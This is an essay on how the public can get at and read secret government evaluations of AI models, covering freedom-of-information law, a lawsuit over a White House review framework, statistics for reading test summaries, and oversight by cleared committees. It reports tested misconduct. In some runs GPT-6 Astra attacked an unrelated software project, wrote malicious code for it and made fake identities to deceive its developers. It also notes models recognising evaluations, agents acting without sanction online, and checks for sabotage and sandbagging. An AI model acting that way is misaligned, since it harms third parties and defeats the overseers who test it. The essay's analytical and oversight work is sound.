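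**Exemption 3** covers information that another statute protects. The NSA has its own broad statute, passed in 1959, so it is a poor place to ask about the classified cyber benchmark. CAISI may also have one. If its agreements with developers are formal research and development agreements under federal technology-transfer law, CAISI can withhold some commercially sensitive results for up to five years, including results its own staff produced. A requester should therefore find out what kind of agreement CAISI signed before asking for scores.

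**Exemption 4** covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. The Supreme Court made it much easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, requested data on how much each store took in food stamps. Lower courts had required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court found no such requirement in the Act. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

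A confidentiality clause in an access agreement serves as the government's promise to keep a document private. A developer therefore no longer has to show that a rival would profit from the document, only that it treats the document as private. But the information still has to come from the developer. If CAISI ran the test, the score is CAISI's own work. To withhold it, officials would have to argue that it reveals something the developer told them, or rely on Exemption 3.

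**Exemption 5** covers internal records that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit, such as legal advice, presidential communications and discussions that come before a decision. Because it protects candid drafts, it is the most likely ground for withholding an unpublished CAISI report. The protection for internal discussions doesn't cover rules that an agency has adopted and applies, because the Act was meant to prevent a body of secret law, as the Supreme Court explained in 1975.

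Agencies can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used for a secret salvage operation in the 1970s. This response may be legitimate when nobody has announced the test, but it is hard to defend when a developer's system card describes it.

Whichever exemption an agency claims, it must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt part. Since 2016, it may withhold the exempt part only if it foresees harm from disclosure or a law forbids disclosure.

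### Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director

The lawsuit over the review framework is the best test of these rules so far. The August request covered six categories of records: the framework's text, the companies involved and the legal authority for it, and the same three categories for GOLD EAGLE, with its terms in place of the text. GOLD EAGLE, announced on July 14, is a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies coordinate the repair of software flaws.

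ONCD replied on August 17 that it would take more than 20 days "due to limited resources". Protect Democracy appealed the next day. The export-control bureau and the Treasury did not rule in time on the request for faster treatment. On September 1 the group sued all four agencies, but not NIST or the NSA. The case therefore won't directly settle what CAISI has to release about its own tests.

Protect Democracy also asked for an early court order. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) proposed that the agencies finish searching by September 15 and produce the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30. The group argued that new models were going through the secret review every few weeks, so a victory a year later would be useless. It also pointed out that Congress was about to decide whether to renew a law that GOLD EAGLE depends on.

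In September the two sides reached an agreement. The fullest account of what followed is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarizes the government's letter and index. In a joint report to the court on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories:

1. The text of the framework.
2. Records given to AI companies that disclose the terms of taking part in GOLD EAGLE.
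3. Documents identifying the "trusted partners" that get covered models early.
4. Records identifying the legal authority for both programs.

The group gave up its request for the names of the participating AI companies. That may have been a poor trade, because reporters had already named several of them, while the trusted partners are mostly developers' customers, whose names are easier to call confidential.

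On October 30 the government withheld everything. Its index lists 30 records, with 60 pages in total.

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

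Officials said they could not reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release.

Even so, the index shows that the framework companies and senators had been arguing about since August is seven pages long. The first message about trusted partners is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving customers before they had finished the rules. The only record cited for the legal authority is a draft executive order written nine days before Trump signed the final version. If there is a separate legal opinion, officials either did not find it or did not think it fell within the request. The index also lists nothing described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. A requester could challenge the search on both omissions.

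Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of November 6, and none has been reported since. The October reply is the latest known stage of the case. Both sides would usually next ask the judge to decide based on written arguments and sworn statements.

### Classified and unclassified

On August 3, an unnamed White House official said of the framework that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Twelve weeks later, the government claimed that the framework was exempt from disclosure under Exemption 1, which covers only classified information.

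Officials may have classified the document after one of them called it unclassified in August. The 2009 executive order on classification lets an agency classify a document after somebody has requested it, if a very senior official takes part in or directs the decision. This would be legal if releasing the contents could damage national security, but the official who called the text unclassified would need to explain that earlier statement. Protect Democracy can ask who classified the document and when.

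It is also possible that only part of the text is classified, such as the threshold at which a model becomes "covered". The plaintiffs had already said in their complaint that they did not want classified benchmarks or thresholds, and they argued in their memorandum that Trump's order calls only for the benchmarking to be classified. Officials are supposed to mark each portion of a classified document with its level, so the unclassified parts should be easy to find. Officials could black out the secret paragraphs and release the others, unless another exemption covers those too.

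Or the official may have been wrong. Courts look for an official, documented disclosure of the same information, and they don't usually hold the government to an anonymous remark in a news story.

The wording of the refusal also does not match any classification level. According to Bot Mutiny, the government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The 2009 order uses "damage" for confidential information, "serious damage" for secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret. The mismatch may only be loose drafting, but the level of classification is a basic fact that the government should be able to state.

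The other exemptions look like weaker grounds for withholding the framework. The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defenses that companies share with the government. But officials wrote the framework themselves, and though it may contain some information from a company, surely not all seven pages do.

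Exemption 5 protects internal discussion only until officials adopt a rule, and the administration has been saying since August that the framework is finished. The government's best argument is the exemption's privilege for presidential communications, which can extend to final documents. In *Council on American-Islamic Relations*, a case about screening visitors to the United States, the Department of Homeland Security used this privilege to withhold in full a report required by a 2017 executive order. But in 2013 a federal judge refused to apply it to an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely within the government. Officials went further with the framework by showing it to companies with their own interests at stake.

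*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that companies came to Washington on August 4 to review the "current draft", but the version in the index is dated July 31. If officials changed the text after the meeting, the document in dispute may not be the one the government now uses. If July 31 is the final version, the claim that it is still part of an internal discussion is hard to believe.

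The government's case for withholding is probably strongest for the messages about trusted partners. It says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists, and after *Argus Leader* that may be enough to withhold them. But a name is no longer confidential once the partner has announced its own access, and an email usually contains other information that this argument may not cover.

A judge could read all seven pages of the framework in half an hour. It is unlikely that every sentence is exempt, but judges are cautious about overruling national security claims, so Protect Democracy could still fail to obtain the most important page.

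### Asking about AISI

In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to AISI because AISI is part of a government department. Parliament exempted another new research body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, from the Act, but has not exempted AISI. Anyone can request records, wherever they live, and usually for free. The department can refuse if finding the records would cost more than £600, which it calculates as 24 hours of staff time, so a narrow request is less likely to exceed the limit.

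Some British exemptions are absolute. For the others, officials must apply a public interest test and release the information unless the case for withholding it is stronger.

| Section | What it covers | Public interest test? | Likely use for AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information supplied by, or relating to, listed security bodies | No, absolute | Intelligence about attackers |
| 24 | Information whose secrecy is required for national security | Yes | Dangerous findings and attack methods |
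| 35 | The making of government policy | Yes | Advice to ministers about results |
| 41 | Information obtained from others in confidence | Absolute, but the law of confidence has its own public interest defense | Developers' technical details |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes | Safeguard designs, perhaps bad scores |

AISI is not one of the bodies listed in section 23, so the section doesn't automatically cover its records. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, is listed, and it includes the National Cyber Security Centre. If the centre supplied a paragraph of an AISI report, AISI can withhold that paragraph without weighing the public interest. The section also covers information "relating to" a listed body, a broad phrase that could include AISI's notes of a joint meeting. It should not cover a whole test merely because AISI later sent the centre a copy of the results.

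To withhold the rest of a sensitive report, AISI would have to rely on section 24 and explain why national security requires secrecy. But a requester may not learn which section applies, because tribunals have let departments cite sections 23 and 24 as alternatives to avoid revealing whether a security body was involved.

Developers would care most about sections 41 and 43. Section 41 applies only to information that AISI obtained from somebody else, so it is doubtful at best that it covers a score AISI produced itself. The same doubt applies to an access agreement, because a tribunal has held that a negotiated contract is generally not information obtained from the other party. To withhold information under section 43, AISI would have to show that disclosure would be likely to harm somebody's commercial interests, then weigh that harm against the public's interest in knowing. This standard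 is harder to meet than the one *Argus Leader* sets in America.

Once the government has made a policy decision, section 35 no longer protects statistical information that officials used as background to it. A requester could argue that test scores are statistics. AISI might also rely on the Act's qualified exemptions for information it intends to publish and for ongoing research.

There is no known request for AISI's own test results, and no known ruling on one. Predictions about how these sections would apply to AISI therefore rest on the statute and on cases about other departments.

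The most useful of these is *Elsbury v. Information Commissioner* (2025). In 2023 Thomas Elsbury asked the tax authority, HMRC, whether and how it used AI to check claims for research tax relief. HMRC at first said that it held relevant information but would not release it. Later it refused to confirm or deny that it held any, arguing that an answer would help people cheat on their taxes, and the Information Commissioner agreed. The tribunal overruled them both, because HMRC could not take back what it had already confirmed and because the tribunal thought the Commissioner had given too little weight to the public interest in transparency about the use of AI.

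AISI would find it similarly awkward to refuse to confirm a test that a developer had described with AISI's agreement. But Elsbury waited more than a year and a half for his ruling, and the tribunal ordered HMRC only to say whether it held the information. The case also concerned tax collection, not national security, and decisions at that level don't bind other tribunals.

In June 2026 the Commissioner issued a decision on the Home Office's evaluation of AI tools for asylum cases. This case is closer to AISI's work because it concerns a government's assessment of AI. However, the Home Office was evaluating tools for its own staff, so the case is a poor guide to how the Commissioner would treat AISI's worry that a developer will stop giving it access to models.

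AISI's report on the Zero Energy network would be a good first test. A requester could ask for the November draft and any changes OpenAI requested. Since the final report is out, AISI could no longer say it planned to publish it later. It might claim that disclosure would inhibit frank discussion among staff, but it would have to argue this about a report on finished work.

### Asking the European Commission

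EU citizens, residents and companies have a right to the Commission's documents under Regulation 1049/2001, and they don't have to give a reason for requesting them. The right covers documents the Commission received as well as those it wrote, so in principle it includes whatever a developer sends the AI Office.

The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would harm public security, defense or international relations, regardless of any public interest in the document. The exceptions for commercial interests, investigations and internal decision-making do not apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

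Article 78 of the AI Act also imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act, to protect trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections and investigations, and public and national security. The article doesn't repeal the older regulation, so the Commission would have to read the two together. It would probably treat Article 78 as evidence that disclosure would harm one of the protected interests.

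The bigger obstacle may be that the EU's courts let the Commission presume, in several kinds of investigation including cartel cases, that the whole file is confidential without examining each document. Officials could ask the courts to extend this presumption to evaluations of AI models under Article 92. If the courts agreed, the EU's strong powers to obtain models would produce large files that outsiders could rarely see, at least until an investigation was over.

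Complaining to the Ombudsman is free, but the Ombudsman can only recommend disclosure. The General Court can annul a refusal, but the process is slow. A *New York Times* journalist asked the Commission in 2022 for text messages between its president and the head of Pfizer, and the court ruled in the newspaper's favor in May 2025. AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

### Which requests have a real chance

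A sensible requester asks for procedures, contracts, counts and dates first, and findings later. The estimates below are judgments based on the exemptions, since nobody has litigated most of these requests.

| Record | Main obstacle | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Number and dates of tests, by type of danger | Officials say no such list exists | Good |
| Final policy on what staff may publish | Officials call it a draft or part of policymaking | Good |
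| Contracts with outside testers | Prices and technical details | Good, with deletions |
| Access agreements with developers | Commercial confidentiality | Fair, with deletions |
| Test plan for a released model | The tasks are still in use | Fair for the method, poor for the tasks |
| Changes that developers requested to a report | Internal discussion and confidentiality | Fair in Britain, poor in the United States |
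| Unpublished scores for a released model | National security and commercial confidentiality | Uncertain in Britain, poor in the United States |
| Transcripts, attack code and dangerous biological answers | National security | Almost none |

The framework case shows that even a request for procedures may fail. Seven pages of rules should have been among the easiest records to get, and Protect Democracy had experienced lawyers. But a refusal to release rules looks much worse than a refusal to release attack code, and it is easier to challenge.

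A refusal is suspicious enough to appeal if the agency claims the same exemption for every page, finds no releasable material it can separate from the rest, or changes its justification after a challenge. The same is true if the agency says no records exist but the evaluator has already published a figure that must have come from one. NIST, for example, announced "more than 40" evaluations, so it presumably kept a list of them.

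The early records also help with later requests. A contract may name the report that the contractor had to deliver, and a list of tests gives the dates. The requester can then ask for a specific document, and the agency would find it hard to refuse to say whether it exists.

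## Writing and reading a summary of secret findings

Requests for unpublished scores will probably fail, so most people will see only a summary of a secret test. The evaluator may publish its results without the models' names, an official may give a one-sentence verdict, or the developer may describe the government's test in its own system card. A summary can be accurate and still mislead, often because it leaves out a number that the testers have.

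### Results without the models' names

AISI published its first test results in May 2024. It had tested five models already on the market, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow (AISI, 2024). AISI's *Fourth progress report* dates the tests to April. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted at the time that outsiders did not know which models AISI had tested or whether it had the latest versions.

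Readers could still learn that most of the models answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhDs, and that simple attacks got past the safeguards. Under attack, the models answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. The missing names mattered more in the tests of independent work on a computer. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, while Green, which buyers could not identify, completed less than 10%.

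AISI sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model. AISI gave no reason in its post for hiding the names from everyone else, although anyone could already buy the models.

Anonymity also makes inconsistencies in a report harder to resolve. AISI's opening summary described all the tested models as highly vulnerable to attacks, but its attack results cover only Red, Purple, Blue and Green. AISI also wrote that it had evaluated Green on both short and long tasks, then two sentences later that it had not assessed Green on the long ones. Neither inconsistency changes the conclusions much, but outsiders can't run the tests on Green themselves because they don't know which model it is. Readers can check a headline claim against the number of models behind each result.

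AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 pools research on more than 30 systems, again without naming them. In its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the UK government promises a "clear, authoritative picture" of what the most advanced systems can and cannot do. The report is good evidence of what they can do but weaker evidence of what they can't, because AISI acknowledged that it often could not fine-tune the models, did not give them as much computing power as they could use, and did not always build special software to help them.

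Many of the charts show the best result by any model up to each date, so readers can't tell how a typical product performs. Lines like these can never go down, so readers also can't see when a new model does worse than an old one. In one comparison, AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find an attack that reliably defeated one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The comparison shows that strong safeguards are possible, but AISI also found that some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available attacks.

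The report's relative scores are also easy to misread. AISI wrote that models now beat its expert baseline on open-ended science questions by up to 60%. The experts scored 38% in biology, so the best models scored about 61%, not the 98% a reader would get by adding 60 percentage points. AISI published the baseline in a chart caption, but a news story that quotes the 60% figure will probably leave it out.

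### Verdicts in one sentence

After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the company had gone through the standard testing process with the government and that the government had not asked for any changes, according to *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. His statement could be true even if the testers found something worrying. They may have thought OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, or found the danger too late to ask for changes. They may also have tested only the model's hacking abilities. Readers can't tell from Brockman's statement which of these happened, or whether the essay's author is right to doubt that the government's testers understand what is going on.

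Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's verdict was even shorter: "we trust Anthropic". *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a personal blog post, quotes it from Axios. The verdict expresses trust in a company but contains no information about a model.

A short verdict is more useful when the evaluator also publishes the count behind it. AISI announced in spring 2026 that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model succeeded in two out of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Someone told only that the model completed the attack might assume that it can do so every time.

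### OpenAI's account of AISI's tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, briefly describes tests by AISI. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the network, so Astra couldn't harm anyone. In some runs Astra attacked an open-source software project unrelated to the exercise, for example by writing malicious code for it and creating fake identities to deceive its developers.

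This happened in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when AISI explicitly ruled out using it. The passage also includes the caveat that Astra often considered whether its surroundings might be simulated, and that AISI did not yet know how much this affected its behavior.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing such an unflattering result with the counts, but the counts are easy to misread. The attacks fell from 60 to two because AISI changed the instructions, not because the model improved. A clear prohibition made these attacks about 30 times rarer in the simulation, so users who forget to include one take a much larger risk. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra safety concerns*, a post on a software vendor's blog, misreads the drop as a real improvement and attributes the 60 attacks to "an earlier configuration".

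The passage on AISI does not state which version of Astra the institute tested, when, for how long, or with which safeguards. OpenAI gave more of these details for Apollo Research, a private evaluator whose results come next in the card. Apollo tested a near-final version for three days and could read the model's written reasoning on two of those days. A system card can therefore include such details.

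AISI compared Astra unfavorably with previous OpenAI models in its own account of September 28. The passage in the system card has no such comparison, but in the card's opening overview OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that Astra more reliably does what people intend.

Both statements can be true, because OpenAI's overall claim covers many kinds of behavior, while AISI tested a narrow kind of misconduct. OpenAI's evidence includes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. But on launch day, the overview included a favorable comparison, and AISI's result appeared without one. OpenAI later listed changes to the card on September 9, 22 and 29, and none of them mentions AISI.

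There is no evidence that OpenAI removed the comparison. AISI may not have finished testing the older models by September 3, since it was still running follow-up experiments. AISI could settle this by saying when it finished those tests.

Anyone reading a system card should also search the whole document for the evaluator's name, because some findings may appear outside the passage on the evaluator's tests. OpenAI, for example, mentions another AISI finding in a later section on monitoring, that the length of the tasks Astra can do without writing down its reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

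### What drug companies left out

Drug rejections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offer a way to measure how much companies omit when they describe a government's confidential findings. When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it explains why in a "complete response letter" to the company. It kept most of these letters confidential for many years. Herder (2018), in *Reviving the FDA's Authority to Publicly Explain*, points out that the company's press release was often the only public information about them. Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) contrasts the FDA with the European Medicines Agency, which has to publish such information.

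FDA staff who could read the letters compared them with the companies' press releases in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015). They covered all 61 applications for which the FDA's drug center first issued such a letter between August 2008 and June 2013. *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015) reports that 48 of these applications were for ordinary new drugs and 13 were for biologics, which are medicines made from living things. The FDA staff divided each letter and press release into separate statements, sorted the statements into seven subject areas, and checked which of the FDA's points the company had mentioned.

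The companies had left out most of them:

- They issued no press release for 18% of the letters, and 21% of the time they issued one that matched nothing in the letter, according to BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015). In more than a third of cases, then, the company told the public none of the FDA's reasons.
- The press releases matched only 14% of the FDA's statements, as The Pharma Letter's *BMJ study shows pharma companies routinely fail to publicly acknowledge reason* (2015) reports.
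- Seven letters raised higher death rates among patients in the trials. AJMC's *Should FDA's Complete Response Letter Be Public Knowledge* reports that only one press release mentioned this. One in seven is also 14%, so companies disclosed deaths no more often than anything else.

Lurie argued for publishing the letters but noted in Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) that the FDA has a legal duty to protect trade secrets. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters about drugs it had since approved, blacking out confidential commercial information. In September it added 89 more about pending or withdrawn applications and said it would publish future letters promptly.

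System cards do not necessarily contain only 14% of what government testers find. A system card is much longer than a press release, and OpenAI's included bad news. An FDA letter records a decision with legal force, whereas AISI only gives the developer its findings. FDA letters also rarely contain anything a criminal could use, so the agency had less reason to withhold parts of them.

However, the incentive is similar. A company that wants to sell a product chooses which official criticisms to repeat, and its readers can't see the ones it omits.

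The study's method would also work for AI. Lurie and colleagues published percentages from confidential letters without releasing the letters. AISI could do the same with the reports it sends to developers, by splitting them into statements and publishing the share that appears in the system cards. This would show how far the public can rely on developers' accounts without revealing any dangerous findings.

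### What a usable summary contains

An evaluator can include all of the following without helping an attacker.

- **The version of the model.** AISI noted in the *Trends Report* that it sometimes tested models before release or with different safeguards from the public version. A customer needs to know whether the result applies to the product on sale.
- **The dates of the test.** A developer may have blocked an attack or changed the model since then.
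- **Whether safeguards were on.** According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its cyber tests run with some safety filters off and access to the open internet. The scores therefore show what a model can do, which may be far more than an ordinary customer can get out of it.
- **The number of attempts, and how the testers counted successes.** In its hacking exercises of 2024, AISI gave models three attempts and counted a task as solved if one of them worked. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of five would solve such a task 49% of the time.
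- **Elicitation effort.** In one experiment for the *Trends Report*, AISI spent two weeks improving the software around a model, and its success rate on hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. If the testers had skipped those two weeks, they would have reported the lower score.
- **Uncertainty.** A range is more informative than a single figure, but readers also need to know what the range covers.
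- **What the evaluator left out, and why.** It can name the kind of material without revealing it. OpenAI did this in its account of Astra's safeguards, where it explained that its internal report has further details that might help attackers.
- **The developer's influence on the text.** The evaluator should say whether the developer could comment on the summary, change it, delay it or block it, and how many of its changes the evaluator accepted.

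The unit of counting can also mislead readers. The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's finding that AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts. A single attempt could contain several instances, so the share of attempts with unsanctioned action may be lower than 16%.

For the *Trends Report*, AISI calculated uncertainty by finding the success rate on each task, usually over ten attempts, and then measuring how much the rates varied between tasks. The standard error is

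SE = s / √n

where *s* is the standard deviation of the success rates and *n* is the number of tasks. With 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the standard error is 8 points, and a 95% range extends about 16 points either side of the average. This range shows how much the average might change with a different set of similar tasks. It doesn't show how much better the model would have done with another two weeks of elicitation.

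The next table compares three of the summaries with the list.

| | AISI, May 2024 | AISI, December 2025 | OpenAI on AISI's tests, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Withheld | Withheld | Name only |
| Dates | Month, in a separate post | Models' release dates | Missing |
| Safeguards | Public models, with and without attacks | Varied between tests; seldom clear for a single result | Missing |
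| Attempts | Included | Included | Included for one test, missing for the other |
| Elicitation | Software described | Described for one experiment, with general limits | Scenario described, effort missing |
| Uncertainty | Some results | Error bars and method | General caveats only |
| Omissions | Only a selection, no reason | Methods for high-risk tests, to prevent misuse | Missing |
| Developer's influence | Missing | Missing | Missing |

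The last row is the most worrying one. Even in AISI's own publications, readers can't find out whether a developer asked for changes.

A complete summary need not be long. Here is an invented example:

> We tested the release version of Model X from March 3 to 14, with safeguards off. It tried to break into 60 simulated networks, each with a different design, and never succeeded. At 95% confidence, its true success rate in these conditions could be as high as 5%. Three staff spent eight days on elicitation, and more time might have improved the result. We have left out the network designs because we still use them. The developer read this summary and asked for two changes. We corrected a date and refused to remove the sentence about elicitation.

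### Why "no instances" needs a number

The figure of 5% in the example comes from a short calculation. Let *p* be the true chance that the model succeeds in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

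(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If the true success rate were above 4.9%, 60 attempts would all fail less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly this limit.

| Attempts without a success | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 2,700 | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% |

A 5% success rate is not reassuring if an attacker loses little by failing. Somebody who could try 100 times would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

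Readers can't calculate an upper limit on how often a behavior occurs without knowing the number of attempts. OpenAI's card states that AISI found "no instances" of Astra sabotaging AI safety research in one of its tests, but the passage doesn't give the number of runs. If there were ten, the true rate could be 26%. The *Trends Report* does give a number, stating that AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts for models reasoning openly about deliberately doing badly on a test and found none. If the transcripts were independent and AISI's automated monitor would have spotted such reasoning, the rate was probably no more than about 0.1%.

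Independence is a strong assumption, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If testers make ten attempts at each of six tasks, in the worst case readers learn no more from the 60 attempts than they would from six, and the highest compatible rate is 39%. A summary should therefore give the number of different tasks as well as the number of attempts.

Even a large number of runs can't make up for an unrealistic test. Apollo found no false labels in 20,000 runs of a control test in which it told Astra what harm inaccurate data would do. Yet Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehavior it measured substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Its testing time was short, and at one of the higher reasoning settings, 41% of Astra's samples showed awareness of being evaluated. The calculation gives an upper limit only for how often the model misbehaves in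 the test, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently elsewhere.

### What silence means

Many tests have no summary at all. What readers should conclude from that depends on how the evaluator decides what to publish.

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tests and 30 give worrying results. It publishes 80% of the reassuring results but only 20% of the worrying ones.

| | Published | Withheld | Total |
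|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Worrying | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Of the 38 withheld results, 24 are worrying. Somebody who knows that a test took place and sees no result should therefore raise the chance of a worrying result from 30% to 24/38, or about 63%. In the notation of probability, with W for a worrying result and S for silence:

P(W | S) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

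The published results are misleading too. Only 6 of the 62 are worrying, so the problem looks like 10% when it is really 30%.

Under a total ban, all 100 results stay secret, so the reader learns nothing from silence and the chance remains 30%. This gives the public less information than selective publication, but it doesn't make any particular model look worse than it is.

These percentages are invented, and nobody outside the evaluators knows the real ones, but the direction of the effect is much more certain. Whenever an evaluator is more likely to publish good news than bad, its silence is evidence of bad news. Developers can strengthen the effect by announcing their own good results, because the results that remain secret are then worse on average.

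The reader also has to know that the test happened. Suppose there are another 100 models that the evaluator never tested, 30 of which would have given worrying results. An outsider who can't tell the two groups apart sees 138 models without a result, of which 54 (39%) would worry a tester. An evaluator that hides its list of tests makes its silence less informative, which may suit it if it is holding back bad news.

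Selective publication is also unfair to some developers. In the example, the evaluator withheld good results for 14 models, perhaps for a sound reason such as protecting a test still in use. Customers who understand the odds will distrust those models along with the dangerous ones.

### Fixing the publication rule in advance

An evaluator can prevent this by deciding what it will publish before it sees any results. The simplest rule would be to publish a summary of every test of a released model within, for example, 60 days. A missing summary after the deadline would then be evidence that the evaluator broke its rule, and outsiders would know what to ask about.

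A rule about what to withhold needs careful wording, because it can look neutral and still hide mostly bad news. For example, if evaluators withhold any report that contains working attack code, they will publish only the reports on models that failed to write any. A better rule would be to remove the code and always publish the result.

Officials may object that a test might reveal a danger so serious that they would want to delay even a one-line result. If the evaluator delayed only the alarming results, people would soon learn that a delay means danger. It could avoid this by delaying every result by the same amount of time, long enough for developers to fix most problems. If it needs to withhold a result for longer, it can disclose that it is doing so and set a date to review the decision.

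A fixed rule also protects the evaluator's staff. A minister or developer who wanted to suppress a result would have to ask them to break a public commitment, not just to be discreet. A deadline alone wouldn't prevent vague summaries, so the rule should also set their minimum contents. Somebody outside the evaluator would still have to read both the summary and the full report to check that they match.

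## Oversight by people cleared to see the findings

Governments already let outsiders check the secret work of their intelligence agencies. A few legislators, inspectors and auditors read secret files, question the officials responsible and tell the public some of their conclusions. Overseers like these could do the same for secret AI tests, but neither Britain nor the United States has clearly given anyone the job.

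### Who gets in, and who can stop them publishing

Britain's main oversight body cleared to see secret material is the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), which oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The ISC's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) explains its rules. The Prime Minister nominates nine members from both Houses of Parliament after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, Parliament appoints them, and they elect their own chair. They routinely read highly classified material, and the Official Secrets Act forbids them to disclose it. They can demand documents from the agencies, though a minister can refuse.

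The Prime Minister nominates the members but has limited control over them. In 2020 Boris Johnson wanted Chris Grayling as chair, but the members elected Julian Lewis, and Johnson expelled Lewis from the parliamentary party.

The Prime Minister's power over publication matters more. Agencies first ask the ISC to cut passages, and they must show what harm each passage would do. If the ISC refuses a cut that an agency considers vital, the head of the agency has to argue for it in person. The report then goes to the Prime Minister, who must agree that nothing harmful remains before the ISC can publish it. The ISC marks each cut with asterisks so readers can see where something is missing. A Prime Minister can also be slow to agree. The ISC sent Boris Johnson its report on Russia in October 2019, and the public got it in July 2020, after a general election.

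In the United States, members of Congress can see classified information because of their office, without the vetting their staff go through. The Senate's intelligence committee can vote to publish a secret, and if the president objects, the full Senate decides. The Senate has never overruled a president this way. A senator can't be prosecuted for revealing a secret in a speech on the Senate floor, but colleagues can remove him or her from the committee.

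Cleared overseers also need staff who understand what they read. The ISC's office had 15.1 posts in 2013 and nine in 2024–25, while the bodies it oversees now spend £3 billion more a year. The committee reported that it needed subject experts but couldn't hire them with so few posts. Officials have since agreed to 15 more posts. One current member, Baroness Brown of Cambridge, is an engineer, but no rule requires the committee to have one.

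The ISC is also too slow. It began its inquiry into China in March 2019 and published its report in July 2023. If a report on an AI model took four years, it would be out of date when it was published.

### AISI has moved, and its overseers have not

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI is now in the Cabinet Office, so requests for its records go there.

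Parliament then rearranged its committees to match the new departments. According to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee became the Science and Technology Committee in September, and its official remit shrank to the Government Office for Science. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee scrutinises the business department, which doesn't run AISI either. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee is formally the closest match because it covers the Cabinet Office, but it has no particular expertise in AI.

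Committees sometimes go beyond their remits. The witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) shows that on October 13 its members questioned AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, in public alongside the Cabinet Office's top civil servant. The members also asked developers about their work with AISI, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). So AISI has to answer questions from Parliament, but a committee without routine access to secret files can't use the records to check what de Zoete says about how his staff test models.

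The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy has the same weakness, because its members don't routinely see classified material. They come from both Houses and examine how the government as a whole makes security policy, so they could ask where AISI fits in.

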